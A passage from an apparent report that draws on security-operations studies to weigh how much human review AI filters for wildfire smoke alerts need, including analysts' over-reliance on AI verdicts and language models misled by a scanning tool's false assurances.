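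The same figures support a different conclusion, that analysts would catch more malicious e-mails if they also reviewed the ones the AI clears. Suppose the AI recognises 80% of malicious e-mails, as Bono assumes in his more cautious scenario. Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious e-mails that the AI had flagged, so if the cleared e-mails were closed automatically, they would catch 0.8 × 0.88, or 70%, of all malicious e-mails. Analysts caught 54% of the malicious e-mails that the AI had cleared, so reviewing those too would add 0.2 × 0.54, or 11 percentage points, for a total of 81%. If they reviewed the cleared e-mails without seeing the AI's verdict, and did as well as analysts without AI, the total would be about 87%.

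Making those extra catches takes a lot of time, because most cleared e-mails are harmless. They also matter less as the AI improves. If the AI recognised 95% of malicious e-mails, having people review the ones it cleared, with its verdict shown, would add less than three percentage points to the share caught.

Bono also reports that analysts with AI found 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute. This figure assumes that e-mails the AI clears are closed automatically and that the AI makes no mistakes. It made none on a set of 93 e-mails, 11 of them malicious. In the cautious scenario, the figure falls to 3.1 times. In both scenarios, more than four-fifths of the gain comes from analysts not checking the e-mails the AI has cleared.

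### Gathering evidence for the analyst

An AI tool that gathers evidence avoids some of these problems because a person still handles the alert. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*) built one for a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. It looked up addresses, searched logs, identified the device involved and drafted a report. It could read records but not change anything.

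Analysts ran only three alerts through the tool in the first four weeks. One analyst repeated every lookup by hand because AI-written text could be made up. The researchers then had the tool attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, and analysts used it on 105 alerts over the next nine weeks. Other things also changed during that time, but the result fits the earlier evidence that people check AI's work when checking takes little effort.

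Across 108 alerts, analysts reused at least part of the AI's draft in 91% of their final reports. They kept its verdict in 67% of cases and its recommended action in 69%. They often kept the evidence in the report but deleted the recommendation. The AI labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of network connection that generally looks odd but is normal at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the AI had no tool for finding it out.

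Banstola and colleagues estimate that the most frequent users saved 30% to 50% of their time on each alert, measured against analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. The study had no control group, analysts chose which alerts to use the tool for, and no one independently checked the verdicts. When the AI called an alert harmless and recommended doing nothing, analysts agreed all 38 times, which could mean that the AI was right or that the analysts trusted it too easily.

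A smoke network could use the same design. When an alert arrives, software could fetch the last ten frames, turn a second camera towards the smoke, and look up burn permits and satellite readings. The reviewer would see the images, not just a written summary. This would save less reviewer time than a filter, because someone still has to look at every alert, but reviewers could notice the software's wrong conclusions much more easily.

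### Models that trust a tool's assurances

A model that checks another system's output can over-trust it, much as a person can. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code using notes from a scanning tool. Some notes were false. False alarms reported an existing safety check as missing, and false assurances reported a missing one as present.

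False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. False assurances reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. This pattern held across 11 model set-ups from four companies. Bono's analysts and the radiologists studied by Taib and colleagues had similar trouble when an AI wrongly gave the all-clear.

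Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed on new code. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were wrong, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The study covers only code, but the same risk could arise in a smoke-detection network. A second model filtering the alerts might be told that a camera faces a known steam source and dismiss every plume in that direction. A safer design would have the software first compare the plume's position with that of the steam source, and would keep the detector's low score out of the second model's instructions.

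*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners. They said that as they hand more work to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about missing attacks by relying on the AI.

### The case for a person on every alert

When alerts are few, a filter saves little time. The 110 daily alerts in the California example take 110 minutes to check at a minute each, or about five minutes a day for each of Cal Fire's 21 command centres. A filter that removed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the fires would save about an hour and a half a day across the state, but one fire a day would never reach a reviewer. Some of those fires would raise another alert or prompt a phone call, but the saving still looks too small to justify the risk.

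People can also contribute knowledge that isn't in the image. They may know, for example, that a farmer always burns stubble that week. Such knowledge is more useful than a second opinion on the same image.

The case for having a person check every alert depends on reviewers having time to look properly and forming their own opinion. Bono's results suggest that many reviewers will agree with a label such as "probably fog" if it is already on the screen. Reviewers also need to be good at the task. In the 2010 Australian trial, FireWatch's operators rejected five of the nine research fires that its software had flagged, so having a person check every alert does not guarantee that a detected fire will be reported.

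### The case for reserving people for uncertain alerts

When alerts arrive faster than people can check them, some will have to wait under any policy. In the earlier fog example, 180 alerts arrived in an hour and the reviewer could check 60. A good filter could move a real fire to the front of that queue. But fog is also where a filter is most likely to make the same mistakes as the detector, so an agency needs to test it specifically on foggy mornings.

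A filter can also make reviewers more accurate, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In the one-filter example above, nearly half the alerts that reach a reviewer are real, compared with one in eleven without the filter. But the remaining alerts may take longer to judge, and reviewers who never see the easy ones get less practice.

Sending only uncertain alerts to people works if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. If it confidently mistakes faint smoke for haze, nobody sees the alert. An agency can test for this by running the filter for a while without letting it hide any alerts, and checking which ones it would have discarded. To show with reasonable confidence that it discards fewer than 1% of true alerts, the filter would have to keep the alerts for about 300 real fires in a row. That takes a month at ten fires a day, or two months at five. The test has to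 include fires reported by callers and crews as well as those confirmed by reviewers, because otherwise it leaves out any fire that the reviewers also dismissed.

Once the filter is running, somebody has to check a random sample of what it discards. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposed design for security operations, sends uncertain cases to people and archives the rest for optional review. Staff in a busy centre may well never get to that review, so it would be safer to make a named person responsible for checking a random sample. The agency should also require more evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, as Tsegai and colleagues' system did.

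*SENTINEL-RL* also blocks any irreversible action until a person approves it. In wildfire detection, that rule would let software turn a camera or send a "possible smoke, checking" notice by itself. A person would have to approve cutting power to a town, because restoring it later doesn't undo the harm of the outage.

Sending an engine falls between the two. In the earlier example of graded alerts, seven of the 15 high-grade alerts a day were fires. That 47% chance was well above the 25% threshold for sending a crew at once on a quiet day. Software could dispatch one engine to each of the 15 while a reviewer checked the images and recalled the eight that weren't needed. On the calm day with few crews, the threshold was 77%, so the software would have to wait for the reviewer.
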